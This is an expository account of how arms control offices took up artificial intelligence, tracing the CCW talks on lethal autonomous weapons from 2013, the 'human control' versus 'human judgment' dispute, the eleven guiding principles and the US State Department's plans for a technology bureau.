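# How arms control diplomats and disarmament offices took on artificial intelligence

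## Arms control offices, their forums and the kinds of AI they deal with

Arms control means agreed limits or rules, binding or not, on weapons and military conduct. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Governments have specialist officials for both, who for decades worked on weapons such as nuclear missiles, nerve gas and landmines. People have long disagreed about whether this work achieves much. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), which catalogues agreements for the US Congress, records the sceptics' complaint that such agreements restrain adversaries too little and American forces too much. Defenders answer that the agreements limit arsenals, make rivals easier to understand and guard against surprise.

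Arms control officials took on artificial intelligence in 2013. That year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed to hold expert talks on weapons that choose their own targets. The same officials have since negotiated over AI in Geneva, voted on it in New York and drafted declarations about it for governments to endorse. Much other diplomacy on AI does not involve them.

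### What an arms control official does

Much of the job is drafting. Before a delegation goes into a negotiation, officials in the capital write its instructions, which set out what it may accept, what it must refuse and what it has to refer home. A diplomat who refuses to compromise in Geneva may therefore lack the authority to do so. The officials also have to negotiate the instructions among themselves. In Washington, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies all have a stake in arms control, so the National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff, has long brokered the common position, according to an oral history from Brookings (2016). In Moscow, the Foreign Ministry runs diplomatic strategy and leads the delegation, while intelligence officials, industry leaders and civilian experts may also contribute, according to the American research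 organisation CNA (2024).

Officials also negotiate mandates, the agreed wording on what a negotiating body may discuss and produce, and by when. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a CCW body open to all parties, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 the parties gave it a mandate to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN members. "Elements" are parts of a possible agreement. "Without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether the result will be a treaty, a declaration or something weaker, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted none could both accept the wording. The parties set the CCW's review conference at the end of 2026 as the deadline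 and asked the group to finish a year early if it could.

Delegates argue hard over such sentences. As in den Bosch recalls in *Meet the ambassador*, an interview from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, one negotiation over the group's mandate ran so late that the sound technician had gone home and the projection screen began to retract on its own. Delegates photographed the text with their phones and continued from the pictures.

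Once a body has its mandate, the chair usually drafts a text that might win general acceptance, listens to the objections, and redrafts. For autonomous weapons this draft is called the rolling text, which in den Bosch described as his "best guess" and revised between sessions from 2024 to 2026. The difficulties are often small and exact. For example, if everyone agrees that a human must be involved in the use of a weapon, they still have to decide whether an operator who takes the device out of its box counts. "Probably not", in den Bosch told the meeting, but somebody still has to draw that line in words that armies with very different plans can accept.

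The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is a yearly report to Congress, required by US law, on whether states are keeping their agreements. The department compares the precise wording of each obligation with intelligence, inspection results, open sources and whatever the other government has told it, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur in the result. Only a state that breaks a binding agreement commits a "violation". A state that ignores a political commitment fails in "adherence", and the department records a "concern" where the facts or the law remain unclear. The distinction matters for AI because most of what governments have promised each other about its military use is political, and breaking a political promise does not count as a "violation".

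Career staff give arms control offices their institutional memory. Christopher Ford, who ran arms control work at the State Department as a political appointee, writes in *An Old Guy’s Advice for Staffers and Emerging Leaders in Arms Control* (2025) that he relied on career staff to know which approaches governments had already tried, why they had failed and what the people across the table were like. On technical matters he wanted fluency more than deep expertise, since the national laboratories could supply specialists. That arrangement works well for nuclear weapons but less well for AI, because most of the people who build the leading AI systems work for private companies.

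### The capital, Geneva and the United Nations

Three kinds of workplace share these tasks. A bureau in the foreign ministry, such as China's Department of Arms Control, sets policy and issues instructions. The American bureau is harder to follow because the State Department keeps reorganizing it. The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* counted four reshuffles between the late 1990s and the latest one. Earlier documents on AI refer to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, and later ones to the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. In July 2025 the department merged the latter with its nonproliferation bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, as Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*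 (2026).

The negotiating happens mostly in Geneva, where a number of countries keep a small delegation for disarmament alone. The Netherlands Permanent Representation's *Our team* page lists six diplomats and a management assistant, and the U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament had eight officers and two staff in 2020. Some delegations include military officers; a participants' list from the Conference on Disarmament shows an air force general in Brazil's. By in den Bosch's count, only 12 countries have an ambassador who works solely on disarmament. Elsewhere the ambassador also covers the other international bodies in the city. His own team of six follows nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, outer space and cyber operations as well as autonomous weapons, so AI takes up only part of a few people's week. A normal day starts at nine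 with a caucus of European or Western colleagues, followed by six hours of meetings.

The United Nations has two bodies in this field, and neither makes the decisions. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the secretariat, which services the meetings, advises the chairs and keeps the documents. Its work covers a wide range of subjects. Katherine Prizeman, one of its political affairs officers, has worked on small arms, ammunition and the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 2021 to 2025 she led the office's support for UN talks on cyber security. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva funded by voluntary contributions, has studied AI in weapons and armed forces for the governments that negotiate about them. The word "disarmament" in both names has a broad meaning. A statement by Secretary-General António Guterres on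 UNIDIR's *Who We Are* page includes arms control, non-proliferation and confidence building in the term, which explains why a disarmament office spends so much time on agreements that do not abolish any weapons.

### How the forums decide

How much these officials can achieve depends a good deal on the forum they work in. CCW parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Adedeji Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both UNODA officials, distinguish this from unanimity. A government can join a consensus on a text it partly dislikes and put its reservations on the record, or let the text pass while dissociating itself from particular paragraphs. The rule therefore leaves more room for compromise than the word "veto" suggests. But a single state can still block a decision, and Ebo and Prizeman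 add that other governments with the same objection can then let that state object without voicing their own opposition.

In return, the CCW has all the major military powers among its parties, as in den Bosch stressed. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties in total. States outside the convention may attend the GGE as observers, as may the International Committee of the Red Cross, academics and campaign groups. The GGE is in effect a conference of government delegations, whereas elsewhere in the UN a "group of governmental experts" is a small panel that advises the Secretary-General.

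The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, has 65 member states and likewise works by consensus, even on its programme of work. It and its predecessors negotiated the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Ebo and Prizeman note that it has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Its seven standing agenda items, which UNODA dates to 1997, do not mention AI, although members do discuss new technology. In practice, it matters for AI because it keeps disarmament ambassadors in Geneva for 24 weeks of meetings a year, and the same ambassadors also attend CCW meetings.

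In New York, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security, can decide by majority vote. Every UN member has a seat, and no state can block a majority. Ebo and Prizeman report that in the session of late 2025 the committee adopted 63 proposals, 49 of them after a vote, and held 160 more votes on single paragraphs. But General Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations. Wording adopted over objections is also less likely to count later as "agreed language", the stock of accepted phrases that negotiators reuse without reopening the argument.

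Summits have the loosest rule, voluntary endorsement. At the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, the organisers circulate a text, and governments that support it add their names. Governments can't block the text and don't have to endorse it, so its support has to be judged by which of them endorsed it.

### Treaties, protocols and declarations

The outcome of a negotiation can be more or less binding. A treaty obliges the states that ratify it. A CCW protocol is an additional treaty on one type of weapon, attached to the convention, and governments choose which protocols to join. According to UNODA's list, 121 of the 128 parties have accepted the protocol on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and 99 have accepted the one on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Any party may propose a new protocol, and there are five so far.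 UNODA points out that the fourth, adopted in 1995, banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, which makes it an obvious precedent for a protocol on autonomous weapons. When CCW talks have stalled, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions, willing states have negotiated treaties elsewhere.

A political declaration is a public statement of commitments that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. It is quicker than a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* explains that an American president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty but may not need it for a political commitment. In a 2024 Arms Control Today interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary for arms control, gave another reason to prefer a declaration. She argued that governments had no common definition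 of AI and that a treaty written around today's technology might be out of date almost at once. She granted that the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting its parties update the lists of chemicals it covers, but said governments would have to agree on what the term "AI" covers before they could write it into a binding treaty. Her point is fair for AI in general but weaker for autonomous weapons, because negotiators can define what the weapon does without defining its software.

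Stewart also wanted any binding rule to come with verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. For chemical weapons, companies above certain thresholds declare their activities and let inspectors in. Stewart noted that the launch and debris of an anti-satellite missile test are visible. AI offers little such evidence. It may be impossible to tell from outside whether a drone or its operator picked the target, and a software update can shift that choice from one to the other overnight.

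Rivals that cannot verify each other's compliance can still try confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make misunderstandings less likely. A typical measure is advance notice of missile tests. Stewart said in April 2024 that the United States had offered this to China, which had not taken up the offer.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, underlies all of these. It forbids attacks on civilians, as well as weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately, and it applies to a new weapon from its first day of use. The CCW is part of this law. The basic disagreement in the talks on autonomous weapons is therefore over whether existing law is enough. Some governments hold that it already covers these weapons and only needs to be applied properly, while others want new prohibitions.

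### Three subjects under one name

People in these forums use "AI" to mean quite different things. One is the autonomous weapon, which CCW documents call a "lethal autonomous weapon system". Once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armies want such weapons partly because they could keep fighting where an enemy jams communications, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) notes. The 2021 edition gives the example of the Blowfish A3, a Chinese helicopter drone advertised as fully autonomous and reportedly exported to the Middle East.

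Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons. It covers any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to targeting. Many US officials and experts worry that an intelligence algorithm could mistake a hospital for a military base and that a human would then fire on it (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to press reports, Israel used an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza, and the people who were supposed to review its output did so carelessly. If a human approves each strike, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. Stewart would not comment on the reports, but she said that governments should take steps against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement.

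Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Private companies build most of them, for both civilian and military customers. The same model can draft a lawyer's letter, write a bank's software or help someone look for security flaws in that software. If an army uses it to summarise intelligence, it becomes military AI for that purpose. Diplomats who negotiate over frontier AI have to deal with a company's product and with dangers that may have no connection to any army.

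An arms control office can lead its government's work on autonomous weapons, share responsibility for military AI with the defence ministry and have no say over frontier models. Any claim that arms control diplomats are in charge of AI security therefore has to be checked separately for each of these three subjects.

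## Autonomous weapons enter the disarmament talks, 2013 to 2019

Governments first debated autonomous weapons in a human rights body. On 30 May 2013, 20 countries spoke for up to three minutes each at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). They were responding to Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes him as telling them that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter". Within six months, the diplomats who deal with landmines and blinding lasers had taken over the subject.

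### Heyns's report and the campaign for a ban

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and used the definition already adopted by the US Defense Department and Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wanted a ban. Heyns treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A drone pilot who decides to fire is "in the loop". Someone who supervises the machine and can override it is "on the loop". Heyns doubted that such a supervisor would have much real power, because the machine may decide in nanoseconds and on data that the supervisor cannot easily check.

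Heyns worried that nobody might be held legally responsible for an unlawful killing. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent it, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. Heyns questioned whether commanders would understand the software well enough for that test to work. He also saw problems with suing the manufacturer, since no single person would understand how all the components interacted and victims would have to bring the case in a foreign country. He argued that using a weapon would be unethical and unlawful if nobody could be held responsible for what it did.

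Heyns also asked whether a machine should be killing anyone, even enemy soldiers. If the answer was no, it would not matter how well the machine performed or how many lives it saved on average. He leaned towards no, arguing that machines "lack morality and mortality". But he conceded that such weapons might comply with humanitarian law in some circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers. He asked governments for national moratoria, rather than a ban, on testing, producing, transferring and using the weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. He also asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel, with members from fields as far apart as robotics and philosophy, to report within a year.

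Governments that could build these weapons said they had no present plans to use them. Heyns was not reassured. He pointed out that armed forces had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then started using them for attacks once they saw an advantage in doing so.

Activists had begun calling for a ban a little earlier. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, did so in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic followed that November. In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, according to UNA-UK (2018), a campaign member. The British government had already rejected the idea. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, telling Parliament in March 2013 that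 existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

### How France brought the subject to the CCW

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the CCW's annual meeting in November 2013. After consulting other delegations, he proposed on 11 November that the parties hold a three-day informal meeting on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". They agreed on 15 November and added a fourth day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). Simon-Michel described the informal meeting as "a first step toward building a common understanding" in an email quoted in Arms Control Today's *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (2013). He added that the technology was still under development and that it was too early to say where the talks would lead.

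The proposal met little opposition, probably because it committed the parties only to four days of discussion. The chair would write the report "under his own responsibility", so delegations did not have to agree on its wording. Campaigners wanted far more but supported the plan. Human Rights Watch backed the French initiative before the vote, as JURIST reported in *Rights group encourages UN to address autonomous weapons* (2013), and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) then urged governments to come back in November 2014 and start negotiating a ban. The CCW also appealed to governments like Britain's, which saw no need for new law, because nothing could pass there without their consent.

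Holding the talks under the CCW narrowed their subject. The convention covers weapons in armed conflict, and the mandate tied the talks to its "objectives and purposes". Heyns had warned that governments might also use such robots at home to suppress demonstrations or fight "wars" on drugs. Human rights law governs such domestic use and limits killing more strictly than the law of war does. This concern largely disappeared in Geneva. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes complains that the principles the CCW parties eventually adopted leave out human rights law altogether.

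The word "lethal" seemed to narrow the subject further. Delegates were still arguing about it in 2018, according to the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Some held that lethality was essential because it was in the mandate. Others objected that humanitarian law also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage, so weapons that wound or destroy without killing should count. The group settled on a sentence stating that the word did not affect any existing rule on the conduct of hostilities.

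The talks excluded civilian AI by agreement. According to Digital Watch, the GGE concluded at its first session, in November 2017, that its work should not hamper civilian research. Moyes thought the worry that it might do so was "wildly out of step with reality", since the protocol against blinding lasers had plainly not held back civilian technology. The reassurance still limited what disarmament diplomats could discuss about AI. Their authority covered weapons used in war but not the software industry that would supply the components.

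### From expert meetings to the GGE

The first informal meeting, on 13–16 May 2014, was also the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). Michael Biontino, a German ambassador, chaired the next one in 2015 and circulated a "food-for-thought" paper beforehand. Specialists including the computer scientist Stuart Russell briefed the delegates and urged them to act soon because AI was advancing quickly, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. By the third meeting, on 11–15 April 2016, campaigners were concentrating on how much control a human should keep. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) was a memorandum to the delegates, and *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) was a background paper.

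Later in 2016, at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, the parties replaced these meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). They instructed it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", taking into account all proposals past, present and future. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin explain that the parties kept the mandate broad on purpose. After three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was, and so about how to address it. The main change was that the GGE had to adopt its reports by consensus, so any government could have a sentence removed, whereas Simon-Michel could write up the 2014 discussion as he saw fit.

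Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the first GGE session on 13–17 November 2017 and two more in April and August 2018. Attendance was good for a disarmament meeting. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham (2018) counted 84 countries at the April session.

Gill's group could not agree on what it was discussing. Some delegations said that the lack of working examples made progress difficult, while others said that the weapons already existed. A ship's close-in gun, which fires at incoming missiles on its own within set limits, was one borderline case. One proposed definition covered any system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Another required a system that could understand its commander's higher-level intent and choose its own course of action. Strict rules on the second kind of weapon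 would have barely constrained governments in 2018, because nobody had one. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Russia wanted the group to study future systems and leave existing ones alone.

Gill partly got round the problem with a diagram that delegates called the "sunrise slide". It showed the stages at which people can influence a weapon, from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to assessment afterwards. Governments that could not agree on a single test, such as whether a human must be "in the loop", could agree that people matter at each stage. The drawback is that a government can then claim to keep control through careful design and testing, even if nobody reviews a particular attack. Some delegations answered that spreading control across the stages did not reduce responsibility, since humans remained accountable at every one.

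Gill also kept the disagreements out of the consensus text by recording them in a separate summary, annexed to the 2018 report and issued on his own responsibility. The main text listed four possible outcomes: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The group recommended another ten days of meetings in 2019.

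### Human control or human judgment

The sharpest dispute over wording began in March 2013, when a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in doctrine written two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had described it as "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its sensors alone. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal as long as the system assessed the legal requirements properly. Article 36 compared the two statements and concluded that a promise of "human control" meant almost nothing, because somebody always sets the parameters of a mission.

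Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under its proposal, the operator and those planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A human must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. An attack may include several targets, but control is no longer meaningful if one activation leads to a string of attacks that each need fresh thought. It reasoned that whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain is a moral judgement, which the law requires people to make.

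Others who used the phrase often dropped "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR noted in an early paper that this left unclear what the human was supposed to control. Human Rights Watch (2018) preferred "meaningful" to alternatives such as "effective" or "appropriate", but thought it more important that governments agree that people must be substantially involved in decisions to use force.

The United States objected to the word "control". Since 2012 a Defense Department directive has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for Gill's August session, explains how control differs from judgment. An operator may control every function of a weapon but use hardly any judgment, pressing the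 button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Automation can also do what a person wants by taking control away. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, as the pilot would want, and hands it back once the danger has passed. Washington wanted weapons to carry out their commanders' intentions, and more automation could sometimes serve that aim better.

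The word "appropriate" was also deliberate. The American paper argues that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and battlefield, and gives the example of the Phalanx, a naval gun that can hit incoming missiles much faster than a human gunner can. It adds that the directive reflects "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make targeting decisions. Heyns had praised the directive in 2013 as a form of moratorium. It did impose special approval procedures, but five years later the United States was presenting it as allowing these weapons under certain conditions.

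The two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Article 36's demand for adequate information would also rule out an operator who presses the button by reflex. It also recognised that navies already used automatic defences against missiles, and that the case for their legality rested on the operator understanding the sensor and limiting where and for how long the system runs. The two sides disagreed about whether there should be an international minimum. Article 36 wanted a treaty to require human control over each attack, whatever the weapon. The United States wanted each government to decide how much judgment was appropriate and opposed any new international standard, arguing that technology would soon make it obsolete. Like Mallory Stewart's later case against a treaty on AI, this objection is weaker against a rule about people, such as what an operator must know before an attack.

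Paul Scharre (2017), an American analyst, told delegates at the first GGE session that the specific term mattered less than the reasons for involving humans. But negotiators continued to disagree over the term. Most governments kept using "human control", Australia proposed a "system of control" covering everything from design to use, and countries seeking a compromise, such as Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, suggested substitutes. In August 2019 the US delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's report, although earlier reports had used it. Brazil and Costa Rica were among those who criticised the change, but under the consensus rule the other delegations had to accept the deletion or have no report. They settled on "human–machine interaction", which was broad enough for everyone to accept. The rolling text of November 2024 used the phrase "context-appropriate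 human control and judgement".

### The eleven guiding principles

Ten principles came out of the August 2018 session under the cautious title "possible guiding principles". In 2019, with Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia in the chair, the group dropped "possible" and added an eleventh, which is (c) below. The CCW parties adopted the set that November. In shortened form, the principles are:

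- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle.
- (c) Human–machine interaction, in whatever form and at whatever stage, should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. How much is needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.
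- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States developing or buying such weapons should consider physical and cyber security and the risk that terrorists or other states acquire them.
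- (g) Designing, testing and deploying the weapons should include assessing and reducing risks.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help in upholding humanitarian law.
- (i) Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, balancing military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

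The principles are not legally binding in themselves, and the group adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A principle that restates existing law, as (a) does, adds little because the law already binds states. Moyes observed that no government had ever argued that humanitarian law did not apply. Even so, the principles gave later negotiators agreed language to build on.

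Principle (b), on responsibility, commits a government to answer for what its weapons do, so it cannot excuse a massacre by blaming the software. But the principle does not specify which person must answer, or how much that person must have known. Suppose an officer, acting under orders, releases a weapon to find and attack vehicles across a district for several days, and it destroys an ambulance. The officer may be formally accountable for an outcome he could not reasonably have foreseen. Moyes feared that armed forces would get used to this gap between accountability and foresight, and that responsibility would end up spread so thinly that nobody was responsible.

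A government that accepts principle (c), on human–machine interaction, agrees that people must shape a weapon's use enough to keep it lawful, and that the setting matters. The ICRC (2019), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of humanitarian law, welcomed the addition. The principle leaves open whether anyone has to approve an attack. "Various stages of the life cycle" could include the laboratory. Moyes noted that a government could read "operational context" as narrowly as one particular operation or as broadly as use "at sea". Both Article 36 and the Pentagon could accept the sentence, which helps explain why it passed.

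The principle on legal review, (e), restates a duty from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the provision that gave the British organisation its name. A party to the protocol must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before adopting it. The principle begins "in accordance with States' obligations", so it creates no duty for governments outside the protocol. The United States is not a party, though Heyns notes that it has had its own formal reviews since 1947. Governments need not publish the results, and no outsider checks them. Austria told the GGE that such reviews could not produce international standards, because each country carries them out at its own discretion. A panel of scientists said that software that learns from data is hard to review.

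Some of the remaining principles show what particular governments were bargaining for. The United States was the main force behind (h) and argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties and make incidents easier to investigate (United States 2019). Principle (k) calls the CCW "an" appropriate framework, not "the" appropriate framework, which left room for governments that were losing patience to pursue the issue elsewhere. France and Germany, which had wanted a political declaration, attached the eleven principles to a statement by their Alliance for Multilateralism. Moyes pointed out that they could now say they had delivered a declaration, although the text of the principles had not changed.

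Delegates negotiated these sentences late into the night. The August 2019 session ended at 03:08, according to Ray Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019). Acheson found the final report disappointing. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe Russian diplomats frustrating others in the room at a late session by repeatedly asserting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. In November the parties argued over how long the group should meet in 2020 and 2021. Almost everyone wanted 30 days in total, but Russia alone held out for 20, citing the CCW's poor finances. They compromised on ten days in 2020 and between ten and 20 in 2021, and put off deciding the exact number for a year. The parties also allowed the group to "develop" aspects of a framework as well as consider and clarify them. Russia had objected that the group could not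 change its own mandate.

### Gill's move to the UN's technology office

By then Gill had left disarmament diplomacy. He had joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and worked on disarmament, strategic technologies and international security, according to Zee News' *Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill appointed as UN chief's Envoy on Technology*. His official UN profile lists him as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 2016 to 2018. He then ran the secretariat of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation until 2019, and later headed I-DAIR, a research project on digital health and AI at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. *Amandeep Gill* (2023), a biography from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, confirms that the UN Secretary-General appointed him Envoy on Technology in June 2022.

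A larger post replaced that one on 1 January 2025. The United Nations' *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill* (2025) gives Gill's title as Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He leads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which guides the implementation of the Global Digital Compact, and he also served on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. His work now covers the civilian technology that the CCW had agreed to leave alone.

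Gill's career shows that a disarmament diplomat can move into general AI governance. He spent his years as GGE chair getting governments to discuss a technology they could not define, which looks like useful preparation. But he worked on digital cooperation and health between that post and his current one, and the office he now leads is separate from the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs, so he did not take the subject from one disarmament office to another.

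## Which office in a foreign ministry handles AI, 2019 to 2026

Foreign ministries have had to choose an office to handle AI, and the US State Department has changed that office more than once since 2019. The office in charge drafts the instructions for negotiations, picks the experts who travel with the delegation, and gets to know a particular set of foreign officials. Arms control officials tend to ask what a rival could do with a technology, while economic officials are more likely to ask who will sell it and under what rules.

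The State Department groups its bureaus under several under secretaries. Before 2025, the under secretary for arms control and international security oversaw three, which handled arms control, nonproliferation (stopping the spread of weapons), and military aid and arms sales. Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether this official should be responsible for AI.

### The 2019 plan for a technology bureau

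In 2019 nobody at the State Department was in overall charge of new technologies. A cyber coordinator's office, founded in 2011, ran the department's cyber diplomacy. The three bureaus under the arms control under secretary each handled some of the security questions that other technologies raised. Christopher Ford, who was then assistant secretary for nonproliferation and also did the under secretary's job for 15 months, called this arrangement "bureaucratically fragmented" in *International Security in Cyberspace* (Ford 2020).

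Officials had been working on a remedy since 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later obtained their slides and described the four options in *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021). Three would have given cyber and digital policy to a single under secretary, either for economic affairs, political affairs or arms control. The department chose the fourth, which divided the work, with security going to arms control and the digital economy to the economic side.

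In June 2019 the US State Department told Congress that it would create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies under the arms control under secretary. An ambassador-at-large would lead the bureau, which would have 80 full-time staff and a projected budget of $20.8 million. It would combine the cyber coordinator's staff with the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, a unit of the arms control bureau. Internet governance, digital trade and data privacy would stay with the economic bureau.

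AI was one of eight technologies that Ford listed for the new bureau; others included hypersonic systems, nanotechnology and 3D printing. He argued that the department needed people working on these subjects full time because China and Russia were moving quickly to gain an advantage in them. The bureau would write the department's policy on the security risks of new technologies, deal with international organisations and train embassy staff who had to speak about the subject.

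### Ford's doubts about traditional arms control

Ford wanted the bureau in the arms control chain even though he thought traditional arms control would fail in cyberspace. He said traditional agreements draw a clear line between legal and illegal and regulate particular objects. Cyber operations don't suit this method. Preparations for an attack show few outward signs, so other states can't easily verify a promise not to make them. Private companies and criminals have many of the same tools as governments. Ford also thought it nearly impossible to define a cyber weapon. A broad definition would forbid technology that civilians need, such as the programs companies use to break into their own networks and test their defences, and a narrow one would miss whole categories of weapons.

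Ford concluded that "not doing dumb things is half the battle", by which he meant turning down Russian and Chinese proposals for cyber arms control, which he saw partly as attempts to legitimise censorship. He proposed instead getting governments to agree on voluntary norms and then punishing those that broke them. In 2015 a UN expert group had recommended that states not damage one another's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly had called on all states to follow the group's norms. When Russian military intelligence disrupted websites and television stations in Georgia in 2019, 20 countries and the European Union publicly condemned the attack. In April 2020 the Czech Republic detected preparations for cyberattacks on its hospitals, and the United States and several allies warned of consequences. No major attack followed. Ford credited the warning, though the attackers may have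 had other reasons to stop.

Ford was less impressed by the confidence-building measures that arms control officials often favour. In 2013 Washington and Moscow had set up a channel for cyber incidents between the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and the Russian defence ministry. Ford thought the link might be useful in a crisis, but he criticised the Obama administration for treating Russian hacking as a series of mistakes that would stop once pointed out. Because Russia's interference in the 2016 election was deliberate policy, a hotline could do little to stop it.

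The proposed bureau would develop norms for new technologies and organise allies against norms that Washington considered harmful. Both tasks would need diplomats who understood military risk, which is a reasonable argument for having the bureau report to the under secretary for arms control. But neither task required the experience in drafting and verifying treaties that sets arms control officials apart from other diplomats.

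### Objections from Congress and the auditors

Eliot Engel, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put a hold on the plan in June 2019. *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021) reported that he thought its focus was too narrow. He wanted American cyber diplomacy to "elevate engagement on economic interests and internet freedoms together with security". A rival bill, the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2019, would have put all these subjects in one office. For its first four years, that office would have reported to the under secretary for political affairs or someone more senior. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but the full House never took it up.

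Ford complained in October 2020 that "merely two Members of Congress" were blocking the bureau while America's adversaries faced no such delay. He also cited two expert commissions that had recommended creating it. Congress had stopped the bureau over where it would sit in the department, however, and GAO noted that the commissions had recommended different places for it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the arms control under secretary to oversee it, while the Cyberspace Solarium Commission preferred the under secretary for political affairs or a higher official.

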